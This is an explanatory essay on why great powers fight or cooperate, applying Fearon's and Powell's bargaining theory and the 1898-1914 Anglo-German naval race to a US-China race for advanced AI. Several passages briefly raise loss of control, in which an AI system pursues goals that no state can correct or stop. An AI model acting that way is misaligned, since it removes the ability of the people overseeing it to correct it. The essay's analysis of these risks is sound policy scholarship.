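# Causes of great power cooperation and conflict over transformative artificial intelligence

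## Why states fight or cooperate, and what advanced AI could change

Great powers are the few states strong enough to shape world politics far beyond their borders. Two of them, the United States and China, now compete over artificial intelligence (AI). Some officials and researchers think the country that first builds the most advanced AI could gain lasting power over every other. If they are right, or if governments merely believe them, AI could become a cause of war. It could also become a reason for restraint, because a war between nuclear powers would ruin both, and an AI system that nobody could control would endanger both.

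Before many of them considered AI, political scientists had worked out fairly exact explanations of why some rivalries end in war and others in agreement. They developed these explanations by studying conflicts over territory, armies and nuclear weapons, but most also apply to AI. AI may change how quickly power shifts from one state to another, which matters a great deal to whether states fight or cooperate.

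### The AI in question

Transformative AI, the broadest term in use, means AI whose effect on economies and on power would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, however the system works internally. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection that the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. Its contributors each chose their own definition of AGI, but most also require that the system work with some autonomy. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

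The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. If AI systems improved AI, each generation would help build a better one, which would then make further improvements faster. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. A state that went through one ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Or it might suffer a loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals nobody intended and no state can correct or stop it.

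Experts disagree about how close any of this is, and governments will probably have to choose their policies before that is settled. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They report that forecasts have moved earlier quickly since then, that many researchers now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. In their view, the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the feedback loop. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote one of the chapters in the RAND collection, forecast in 2025 that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement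 and production before they change an economy or an army.

### Why war is a puzzle

Wars kill people and destroy wealth, yet they recur. One can blame irrational leaders, or leaders who collect the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon set both answers aside and asked the harder question of why two rational governments, each acting for its state as a whole, would ever fight. They could have agreed beforehand to whatever outcome the war produced, and avoided the deaths and the expense. Fearon argued that any good explanation of war has to show what stops them from reaching such a deal.

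Several familiar explanations of war do not show why states would fight rather than settle. One is anarchy, the political science term for the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. Anarchy explains why a state can attack if it wishes, but not why it would wish to when it could settle with smaller losses. Another is that both sides expected to gain more than they would lose. This is also insufficient, because two states can both expect a net gain from fighting and still do better by dividing what they are fighting over.

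Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs, this bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the costs, so it exists whenever war costs either side anything.

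This model measures the costs of war relative to the stakes. Fearon points out that two states with little to win from each other have, in effect, very high costs of war, even if neither expects much damage. Conversely, if the prize is lasting dominance, as it might be with advanced AI, the ordinary costs of war look small beside it and the bargaining range shrinks.

The range exists only if there is one true probability of victory, leaders do not love gambling for its own sake, and the states can divide the prize as finely as they like. Fearon considers these assumptions mild. He found three logically sound reasons why states fight instead of settling: private information, commitment problems and stakes that cannot be divided. He thought only the first two were important.

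### What each side hides

Suppose A still puts its own chance of victory at 0.6, while B puts its own at 0.7. A now demands at least 0.5 of the prize and B at least 0.6, so no split satisfies both.

Such disagreements are common, but Fearon asks how they persist between rational governments. If both had the same information, they should reach the same estimate, so at least one must know something the other does not about its own weapons, plans or willingness to suffer. They don't simply share this information because each side also wants a good bargain. A weak state gains by sounding strong, and since everyone knows this, a state's claims about its strength are not very convincing on their own. A strong state may prefer to hide its strength, because that strength is more useful as a surprise in battle than as leverage in a negotiation.

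The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 fits this explanation well. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. It could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe claims of Japanese strength, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

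States can also go to war when they fully agree about who is stronger, if one does not know what war would cost the other. Suppose the odds are the original ones, but A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. B would accept a demand for 0.7 in either case. It would accept a demand for 0.9 only if its cost is 0.3, and would otherwise fight a war worth 0.5 to A. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is 0.3, demanding 0.9 has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is more than the 0.7 A could get without risking war. A rational A therefore demands 0.9 and accepts a 40% risk of war.

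A state can show that it means what it says by sending a costly signal, an act it would not undertake if it were bluffing. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who backed down. These acts also make it harder to retreat, so a signal that clears up a misunderstanding may still cause the war it was meant to prevent.

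AI is likely to make these problems worse. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capability as they would aircraft or missiles, and that current methods of assessing it are imprecise and often inaccurate. A covert cyberattack might also leave a state weaker than it realizes when it enters a confrontation. Governments would also face a version of Japan's difficulty in 1904, because a government that proves it can break into its rival's networks shows the rival which vulnerability to fix.

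In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps concludes from this that a faster and more transparent race could be safer than a slow one, because the danger lies mainly in a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states misjudge each other. Brundage argues nearly the opposite, that speed makes rivals cut corners on safety and security. The collection's editors observe that much depends on whether competitive pressure leaves any room for transparency.

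The theory of war raises a further difficulty for Kreps's argument, because more information prevents only the wars that ignorance causes. Robert Powell, who developed Fearon's theory, illustrated this with Britain's response to Hitler in the 1930s. Britain was unsure what Germany wanted and kept making concessions to find out. As the uncertainty lifted, war became more likely, because Britain concluded that it faced an adversary it would rather fight than satisfy. Clear knowledge of a rival's AI programme might calm a government or confirm its worst fear.

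Another limit of Fearon's theory is that it seems to help much more in identifying dangerous situations than in predicting when one of them will end in war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objected that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular dispute ended in war comes close to explaining why a coin landed heads.

### Promises that will not hold

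In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side will have reason to break it later and cannot bind itself now to keep it. The two sides may then fight even if they know everything about each other.

Disputes over indivisible stakes are also commitment problems. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share and over which France and Prussia went to war in 1870. He doubted that stakes are often truly indivisible, since states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or even draw lots, as some Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) went further, showing that both sides can prefer drawing lots to war even when the prize is indivisible. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning the draw and B has a 40 percent chance. A then expects a payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.5 from war, and B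 expects 0.4, compared with 0.3. But they have no way to make the loser of the draw accept the result.

Rendall and colleagues say that at most one party could win a race to superintelligence, which makes the prize seem indivisible. If Powell is right, a bargain may still be possible. States could share the proceeds or agree that nobody builds superintelligence yet, but they would have trouble trusting each other to keep the agreement.

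The most dangerous commitment problem comes from a shift in power. Suppose now that the prize is worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow, and that a war today decides who gets both. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today, but B is growing stronger. If A fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. To avoid war, B can offer at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow B will have no reason to concede more than A could still get by fighting.

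If A's chance falls to 0.3, a war tomorrow would be worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A, so B must still concede 0.2. Peace then gives A 1.2 in total, so A does not attack. If A's chance falls to 0.1, a war tomorrow would be worth nothing to A, so B need not concede anything. Peace then gives A only 1.0 in total, so A attacks today.

| A's chance of winning tomorrow | Cost of war to A | Value to A of fighting today | Value to A of the best peaceful deal | Outcome |
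|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | A attacks |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Peace |

Both sides can see that the attack is wasteful. War gives A 1.1 and B 0.7, but if B instead gave A another 0.2 tomorrow, A would end up with 1.2 and B with 0.8. B would gladly promise this, but once it is strong it would rather keep the 0.2, and A knows this today. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would like the rising one to give a guarantee, but both know the guarantee would be worthless. This is the logic of preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Fearon thinks this motive is common, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

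Powell showed that the same mechanism lies behind a wide range of conflicts, including civil wars and coups. Fighting breaks out when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the difference between what there is to divide and what the two sides could secure for themselves by force. A rising state can compensate its rival for a slow shift as it happens, but a sudden shift, which an intelligence explosion would almost by definition cause, requires more compensation than the state can hand over at once.

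Some concessions also make the side that receives them stronger. At Munich in 1938 the powers bargained over Czechoslovakia, whose territory was itself a military asset. A state that concedes something like this bargains from a weaker position next time. According to a later model of Fearon's, such bargaining does not routinely cause war as long as each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. Powell found that the danger comes from fairly large jumps in those odds. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a single concession has to change the odds by about 11 percentage points before war becomes certain. Concessions on advanced chips or limits on AI research are of this kind, since they affect who will be strong later. Whether they shift power gradually or suddenly depends on how abruptly AI improves.

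Powell adds a reason for war that does not require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may come to prefer one war to paying indefinitely. In 1953, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying permanently ahead of the Soviets might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the United States would have to consider starting the war itself at the best moment.

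A government would start a preventive war over AI only if it saw the shift in power coming and believed it could stop it by force without unacceptable losses. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would do either. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. Still, Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could plainly see its rival going through an intelligence explosion.

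### Arming, striking first and two games

Even without a rising power, two states that want nothing from each other can frighten each other into an arms race. When one buys weapons to protect itself, the other cannot be sure of their purpose, feels less safe and buys weapons in turn. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which measures that make one state safer make its rival less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of it in 1978.

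Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether current technology makes attack or defence easier (the offence-defence balance) and whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A state can build fortresses without alarming its neighbours, because fortresses cannot be used to invade. When attack is easier and the same weapons serve both purposes, even a peaceful state looks like a threat.

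Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences, such as distinct hardware for military systems. Analysts agree less about how AI will affect the offence-defence balance. Some warn that it will favour attackers, for instance by making new biological weapons possible, while others hope to steer development towards systems that help defenders.

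Fearon objects that the security dilemma can explain an arms race, but leaves unclear why two states that do not want to fight cannot signal this and settle. He accepts that fear can lead to fighting when striking first gives an advantage. An attack by a state that believes its rival is about to strike is called pre-emptive. In the earlier example of a single prize, with war costs of 0.1 for each state, A might win with probability 0.65 if it attacks and 0.55 if B does. A then needs at least 0.55 of the prize to stay at peace, and B will concede up to 0.65, so the range of acceptable splits is half what it would be without a first-strike advantage. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.45, A needs at least 0.65 but B will concede only 0.55. No split is then safe from a surprise attack, although both states would still prefer many splits to war.

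Powell also treats a first-strike advantage as a shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that this advantage is often large enough to make war unavoidable. Even in July 1914, when leaders had strong views about the value of attacking early, he does not find them reasoning that war would come whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks that first-strike advantages mostly aggravate other causes of war by leaving less room for a deal. Some weapons that favour the attacker may even discourage war. If they make total defeat more likely for either side, a state that cares mainly about survival has more reason to avoid fighting.

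Two simple games help classify these situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each side does best by showing restraint if it trusts the other to do the same. The table gives one state's payoffs, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
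|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This state arms, its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| This state holds back, its rival arms | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, arming always scores one point more than holding back, so trusting the rival doesn't change a state's best choice. In the stag hunt, with these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The two games therefore call for different diplomacy. Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, and Fearon thinks two governments should manage this fairly easily by talking if coordination is their only problem. That is a big assumption, because a government may not know which game its rival thinks they are playing.

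Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement. The usual hope is that repeated interaction will provide it, because states that expect to meet again can deter cheating by threatening to punish it. Fearon shows where this fails with the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. A threat to retaliate next time is useless if the person making it may be dead by then. A decisive strategic advantage would put states in the same position, because a state that trusted its rival too much might never be able to retaliate. Whether a race for AGI resembles this game depends on what the states think winning and losing would bring.

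### Nuclear weapons and strategic stability

In the last row of the power-shift table, the high cost of war keeps the peace without any promises. A's chance of victory still falls to 0.1, but war now costs A 0.8. Fighting today is therefore worth 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 to A, less than the 1.0 it would get from even the poor peace. Any cost above 0.2 is enough to keep A from attacking.

Nuclear weapons make war more damaging in this way if they can survive an attack. A state has a second-strike capability when its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate, for example from submarines that the attacker cannot find. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can escape retaliation by striking first. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for the means to do so. It does not require the states to like or trust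 each other.

If this condition lasts, it limits how much AI can change the balance of power. Fearon argued in the RAND collection in 2025 that it will last, because he thinks AGI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or a perfect defence against them. Both tasks are very complex, nobody can rehearse them under real conditions, and the rival can respond with decoys, random movements, computers disconnected from any network and other means of delivery. So even a state with a huge AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. He worries more that AGI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups.

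Rendall and colleagues answer that people who speculate about the limits of superintelligence may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason for humility, but it does not settle whether deterrence will hold, since it counts equally against any confident claim that deterrence will fail. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders' beliefs about AI will shape what they do, whether or not those beliefs are true. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government that fears one may attack first. The danger of war could therefore remain even if Fearon is right about the technology.

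### Three schools and what they expect

Fearon's theory explains how bargaining breaks down, but it explains less about what states want or why they see each other as rivals. The main schools of international relations disagree on those questions. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) compares what each school means by a change in the international order.

Realists focus on the distribution of power. They expect danger when a rising state overtakes a dominant one, and many see the rivalry between China and the United States this way. Liberals see the international order as a set of institutions and rules that can outlive the state that founded them, so the order could survive a relative American decline. They also tend to think that trade restrains states, though much may depend on whether a state expects the trade to continue. Constructivists focus on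 shared ideas and norms. They expect no fixed pattern and usually explain a transition after it happens, which makes their view hard to test in advance.

The constructivist approach deserves attention on AI despite its vagueness, because belief in a race could cause one. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public words or conduct that it is racing the United States to superintelligence, but they fear that it may start to do so if the American story of a race takes hold.

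He and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about the realists' question. The Cold War ended without a war between the superpowers, although the distribution of power changed dramatically. Today's great powers face nuclear deterrence and military technology that favours defence, whereas European leaders before 1914 expected wars to be short and believed that attackers had the advantage. He and colleagues also expect AI to spread power to companies and other private actors more than it concentrates power in one state. They concede that a single power with a foolproof offensive capability could undermine these sources of stability, but consider this unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads so quickly. They disagree outright with those who fear a decisive strategic advantage about how fast a lead disappears, though even a six-month lead could be decisive if that is long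 enough to win.

### How AI might promote peace

AI could also make wars less likely. Rendall and colleagues mostly warn of the dangers, but they list several ways this might happen.

If AI made every country much richer, scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, and growth might ease tensions and encourage liberalisation. This is plausible for disputes over resources but less so for disputes over power, because a state that wants to be stronger than its rival gets no closer to that goal when both grow at the same rate.

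AI could also help states monitor arms control agreements and judge each other more accurately, which would make wars caused by private information less likely. Some scholars also hope that AI advisers would be less prone than human leaders to panic and wishful thinking. Kenneth Payne, whose work on AI and strategy Rendall and colleagues discuss, is not convinced. He suggests that in the Cuban missile crisis, a machine that assumed a perfectly rational opponent might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

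The most far-reaching possibility is that AGI would let states make binding commitments. In the power-shift example, B could have prevented the war by promising A 0.2 tomorrow, if it had been able to bind itself to that promise. If B could entrust the transfer to an AI system that neither state could override, A would have no reason to attack. But such a system could also bind a state to carry out a threat, so Rendall and colleagues expect new opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation. Two rival governments would also have to deliberately create a system that neither could stop. They would need great confidence in its goals, and they would need to have it working before the expected shift in power.

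## The Anglo-German naval race, 1898-1914

Germany announced its challenge to British sea power in advance by passing laws that fixed the size of its future fleet, so Britain had years to see the shift in power coming and decide how to respond. By 1912, Britain had largely won the race that followed. War began two years later over the Balkans, when German leaders worried more about the Russian army than about the Royal Navy. During the Cold War, the naval race still became a standard warning about where arms races lead.

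### Tirpitz's risk fleet

In 1897 Kaiser Wilhelm II put Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz in charge of the Imperial Naval Office. Tirpitz wanted a battle fleet in the North Sea that would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal world power. Under his "risk theory", the fleet only had to be strong enough that Britain, even if it won a naval war against Germany, would lose too many ships to stay safe from its other rivals, France and Russia. He expected Britain to make concessions rather than take that risk.

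In *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900), a draft memo in the archive German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), German planners estimated that their battle fleet would have one-third of Britain's strength under the 1898 law and two-thirds under the amendment then in preparation. They assumed that Britain could not keep its lead because it had many ageing ships to replace and found it hard to recruit sailors. They calculated that by 1920 Britain would need replacement ships amounting to nearly three times the whole German fleet under the 1898 law.

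The 1898 law provided for 19 battleships and the 1900 law for 38. Tirpitz wanted the numbers in law so that the Reichstag, the German parliament, could not haggle over each ship. This protected the programme at home but made it harder to bargain away in talks with other countries. It also made the plan public, so in 1910 a British minister could tell Parliament that Germany meant to have 38 battleships, 20 armoured cruisers, 38 small cruisers and 144 destroyers in 1920 (Hansard, 1910).

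A half-finished risk fleet endangered Germany because it was large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. German leaders feared a repeat of 1807, when Britain had attacked Copenhagen to disable the Danish fleet. Bernhard von Bülow, the chancellor, eventually asked Tirpitz whether Germany really had nothing to fear from a British attack before the German navy became too strong. Britain had the motive for preventive war described in the power-shift example, but it never acted on it, probably because building more ships was cheaper.

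The risk theory also depended on Britain having other enemies at sea. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Japan meanwhile destroyed much of the Russian fleet. These changes let Britain bring more of its ships home.

### How HMS Dreadnought restarted the count

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*. According to History Learning Site, she displaced 17,900 tons, carried ten 12-inch guns and could reach 21.6 knots. Earlier battleships usually had four guns of that size. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, the standard reference book, rated *Dreadnought* equal to two or three of them.

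Britain had far more of the older battleships than any other country, so building the Dreadnought devalued its own lead. In the new class it led Germany by one ship to none. Holding back would not have protected Britain's lead for long, because other navies were also working on ships with more big guns. But the change gave Tirpitz an opportunity, and he decided to match the British design without consulting the chancellor, the foreign ministry or the treasury. His bill of 1906 set a pace of three large ships a year, and a further bill in 1908 raised this to four a year for four years.

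People disagreed at the time about how much value the older ships had lost. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, insisted in 1908 that they still counted. The Spectator (1908) agreed and thought it would be fatal to count only dreadnoughts, as some influential people already favored doing. Counting only dreadnoughts soon became the usual practice, which the historian Lawrence Sondhaus compares to the later counting of nuclear warheads.

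History Learning Site gives the number of dreadnought battleships by year, apparently the year of launch. The table leaves out battle cruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured, and which the site lists separately.

| Year | Britain | Germany | British total | German total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
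| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 11 |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 13 |
| 1913 | 7 | 3 | 26 | 16 |
| 1914 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 17 |

By the end of 1909 Germany was only one battleship behind Britain, which had slowed its shipbuilding just as Germany sped up. The Liberal government wanted money for social reform, and in December 1907 the Admiralty had proposed ordering only one dreadnought and one armoured cruiser for the following year. Germany passed its four-ship law a few months later, so if the British proposal was meant to test whether Germany would return Britain's restraint, the test failed.

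### The scare of 1909

In the autumn of 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was building an extra battleship. Germany had awarded the contract early because a shipyard in Danzig had asked for it to avoid laying off workers. In London, however, the report seemed to fit the fear that Germany would secretly order ships, stockpile their guns and armour, and finish them before Britain could respond.

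McKenna presented the navy's budget to Parliament in March 1909. According to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he said Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by 1911 instead of nine, while Britain would have 16. He said Germany might have four more by April 1912. A letter in The Spectator (1909) set out the competing forecasts for that date, from 13 German ships to the 21 that the opposition leader Arthur Balfour feared.

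McKenna admitted that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building ships (The Spectator, 1909). Two weeks later he told Parliament that the Admiralty had known since the winter of 1907-08 that the arms maker Krupp and the German shipyards were expanding, but had seen no sign then that Germany intended to start ships ahead of schedule (Hansard, 1909). So the British knew about Germany's capacity to build, and the panic was about how Germany would use it.

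The government asked for four dreadnoughts and permission to order four more if necessary, as Papers Past's *Navy Challenged* reported. Conservatives campaigned under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and Britain built all eight. Winston Churchill had opposed the larger programme in cabinet. In *The World Crisis*, his history of the war, he conceded that Britain had been right to build the ships, but wrote that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts.

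Tirpitz did intend to coerce Britain, as the British believed, so this was not simply a case of two peaceful states frightening each other. The British were wrong about the timetable, but their mistake helped to settle the race. The Liberals raised new taxes to pay for both ships and social reform, and pressed on when the House of Lords provoked a constitutional crisis by rejecting the budget. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, takes this as a sign that Britain could raise whatever money it needed to stay ahead. Germany could not, because its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908 and the Reichstag resisted new taxes.

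### Why the Haldane talks failed

In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin to look for a settlement. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who had succeeded Bülow as chancellor, wanted one. He was prepared to accept British superiority at sea if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany could not be called the aggressor.

Britain already had naval superiority and saw little reason to make concessions for it. A promise of neutrality would also have strengthened Germany on the continent, because France and Russia would have had to face Germany without British help. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany.

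On the German side, Tirpitz could block any deal that cost him ships. He was pushing another navy bill at the time, which passed a few months later and added three battleships to the programme. Bönker argues in 1914-1918-online that the talks had no chance of success, because each government wanted an agreement only on terms that favoured it. He also points to pressure from outside the two cabinets. Shipbuilders and arms firms depended on the orders, and navy leagues and the press had turned the fleets into symbols of national standing, so a limit that made sense to a finance minister could look like a humiliation to others.

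Churchill, who had become head of the Admiralty in 1911, later proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in which neither country would start building new battleships. Bönker dismisses such offers as propaganda. The International Churchill Society (2015) disagrees, citing the German ambassador in London, who reported that Churchill was completely serious. Both could be partly right, since a pause would have suited Britain, which was ahead, even if Churchill was sincere.

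By then Germany was turning back to its army. Russia was rearming after its defeat by Japan, and Germany could not afford both the strongest army in Europe and the second-largest navy. In August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts in service (20 battleships and 9 battle cruisers). Counts for Germany range from 17 to 22, probably because several ships were just entering service that summer. Including ships still under construction, Bönker counts 45 for Britain and 26 for Germany. This put Germany at 58 percent of British strength, short of the two-thirds Tirpitz had wanted.

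### Did the race cause the war?

The timing of the naval race is the main evidence against the view that it caused the First World War. The race was past its peak by 1912, diplomats had learned to set it aside, and the crisis of July 1914 began with an assassination in Sarajevo and Austria's quarrel with Serbia. Bönker finds that the race did not cause the decision to go to war. Many historians of the Royal Navy go further and doubt that the race dominated even British naval policy, since Britain had long built warships to counter France and Russia and continued to plan for the defence of a worldwide empire.

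The case for an indirect effect is better. Tirpitz claimed after the war that his shipbuilding had improved the chances of an acceptable peace with Britain. Kircher (2002), in *An Abundantly Full Life*, contrasts this with Churchill's reply that every rivet in Tirpitz's ships had united the British against Germany. Both men were defending their own records, but Britain's conduct fits Churchill's account better. Tirpitz had designed the fleet to keep Britain out of a war, but Britain moved closer to France and Russia as the fleet grew, and in 1914 it fought on their side. The German fleet spent most of the war in port behind a British blockade.

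Without the race, Germany might still have fought France and Russia, but it is less certain that Britain would have joined them. According to Bönker, losing the race also deepened German elites' panic about their country's future as a world power, and this panic was a necessary condition for the risks they took in July 1914.

### Did Germany fight because it feared Russia?

The political scientist Dale Copeland makes a stronger claim in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that the state that starts a major war is usually a militarily strong one that expects a deep and lasting decline. He adds that where there are several great powers, this state must also be clearly stronger than each of the others, because it may have to fight more than one of them.

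Copeland argues that Germany in 1914 was declining relative to Russia, although it was rising relative to Britain. Germany had the best army in Europe, but Russia had more than twice its population, was industrialising quickly and expected to complete a large expansion of its army by 1917. On Copeland's account, Bethmann Hollweg and his colleagues preferred a war in 1914 to a worse one later. They used the July crisis to bring about that war, and made sure Russia mobilised first so that it would appear to be the aggressor.

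There is good evidence that some German leaders thought this way. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, called for war as soon as possible. Tirpitz asked to delay it by a year and a half because the navy was not ready. In the spring of 1914 Moltke urged a preventive war on the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, arguing that Russia would be too strong in two or three years. However, the record of that conversation comes from Jagow's later recollection, and neither occasion led directly to a decision for war.

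Moltke did not run German diplomacy, and many historians read the chancellor's conduct differently, as a calculated risk. In their view, he hoped that Austria would crush Serbia quickly while Russia, not yet ready for war, stayed out, but he was willing to accept a wider war if he was wrong. The political scientist Jack Levy likewise concluded that German leaders preferred a local war to a continental one and counted on British neutrality until very late. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), objects to the search for a single culprit and devotes much of the book to decisions in Vienna, Belgrade, St Petersburg and Paris.

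Bethmann Hollweg's telegrams from the night of 29 July are important evidence about whether he wanted war. After learning that Britain would probably fight, he urged Austria to negotiate. If he was sincere, he was trying to escape a war that Copeland thinks he wanted. Copeland argues that he sent the messages to pin the blame on Russia. The telegrams can support either reading, which is one reason the dispute has lasted.

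The evidence for a deliberate plan seems weaker than the evidence that fear of Russia led German leaders to accept a risk they would otherwise have refused. This more modest claim is enough to make July 1914 a case of the commitment problem, because Russia could not have credibly promised Germany that it would stop growing.

### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularised the term "Thucydides trap" for the danger that arises when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian, traced the war between Athens and Sparta to Athens' growth and the fear it caused in Sparta. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison counted 16 such rivalries over the past 500 years and found that 12 ended in war, including the one between Britain and Germany before 1914. His four peaceful cases were Portugal and Spain in the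 late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the Cold War, and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990.

The 75 percent figure depends heavily on which rivalries Allison included, so it can't simply be read as a probability. Historians remember rivalries that ended in war and can easily overlook peaceful transitions. If Allison had missed eight peaceful cases, the share would fall to half. Joseph Nye, also at Harvard, has objected that it is unclear what counts as one case. Britain let Prussia unite Germany in 1871 without a fight and went to war with Germany 43 years later, which could count as one rivalry that ended in war or two with different outcomes.

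Allison's coding is also disputable. He classifies 1914 as a case of a rising Germany and a ruling Britain, but if Copeland is even partly right, the more dangerous pair was a rising Russia and a Germany that feared its own decline. Steve Chan and other critics of power transition theory add that a rising state has good reason to wait, because its relative position is improving. Allison does not claim that war between the United States and China is inevitable. Two of his four peaceful cases come from the nuclear age, and none of his wars between great powers does, so the average rate of war over five centuries may be a poor guide to the present.

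### From battleships to AI

HMS *Dreadnought* wiped out much of Britain's naval advantage, and a new way of training AI could do the same to a country whose lead rests on older methods. Britain recovered because dreadnoughts still required shipyards, gun factories and tax revenue, and it had more of all three. A leader in AI might not always be able to rely on greater resources. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let others develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run.

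Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying over a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier groups that had privileged information and a stake in competitive policies, and that exaggerated foreign threats. Britain's arms industry and Navy League were in much the same position when they pressed for eight dreadnoughts during the scare of 1909. Their interest in the orders did not make them wrong about Tirpitz's aims, so a government cannot determine a rival's intentions merely by asking who profits from the warning.

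Fear of decline may be the most important parallel. If German leaders took the risks they did in 1914 because they thought their position would worsen, a state that believes it is losing the AI race could be more dangerous than one that is catching up.

Ships were much easier to track than AI systems are. They took years to build, attachés could visit the shipyards, and the laws governing construction were public. Even so, British forecasts in 1909 of the German fleet in 1912 ranged from 13 to 21 ships. Governments are likely to be even less certain about a rival's AI if they cannot agree on how to measure it. Winning was also safer for Britain than it might be in an AI race, because the British had no doubt that they could control their own battleships.

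The other major difference is nuclear weapons. Moltke could recommend war in 1914 because he thought Germany could still win it with bearable losses. Neither the United States nor China can expect such a victory over the other as long as both keep nuclear forces that would survive a first strike.

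## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if every country would hand its dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan, and within a year both had failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons about AI because influential people in a state with a monopoly on a powerful new technology seriously considered giving it up.

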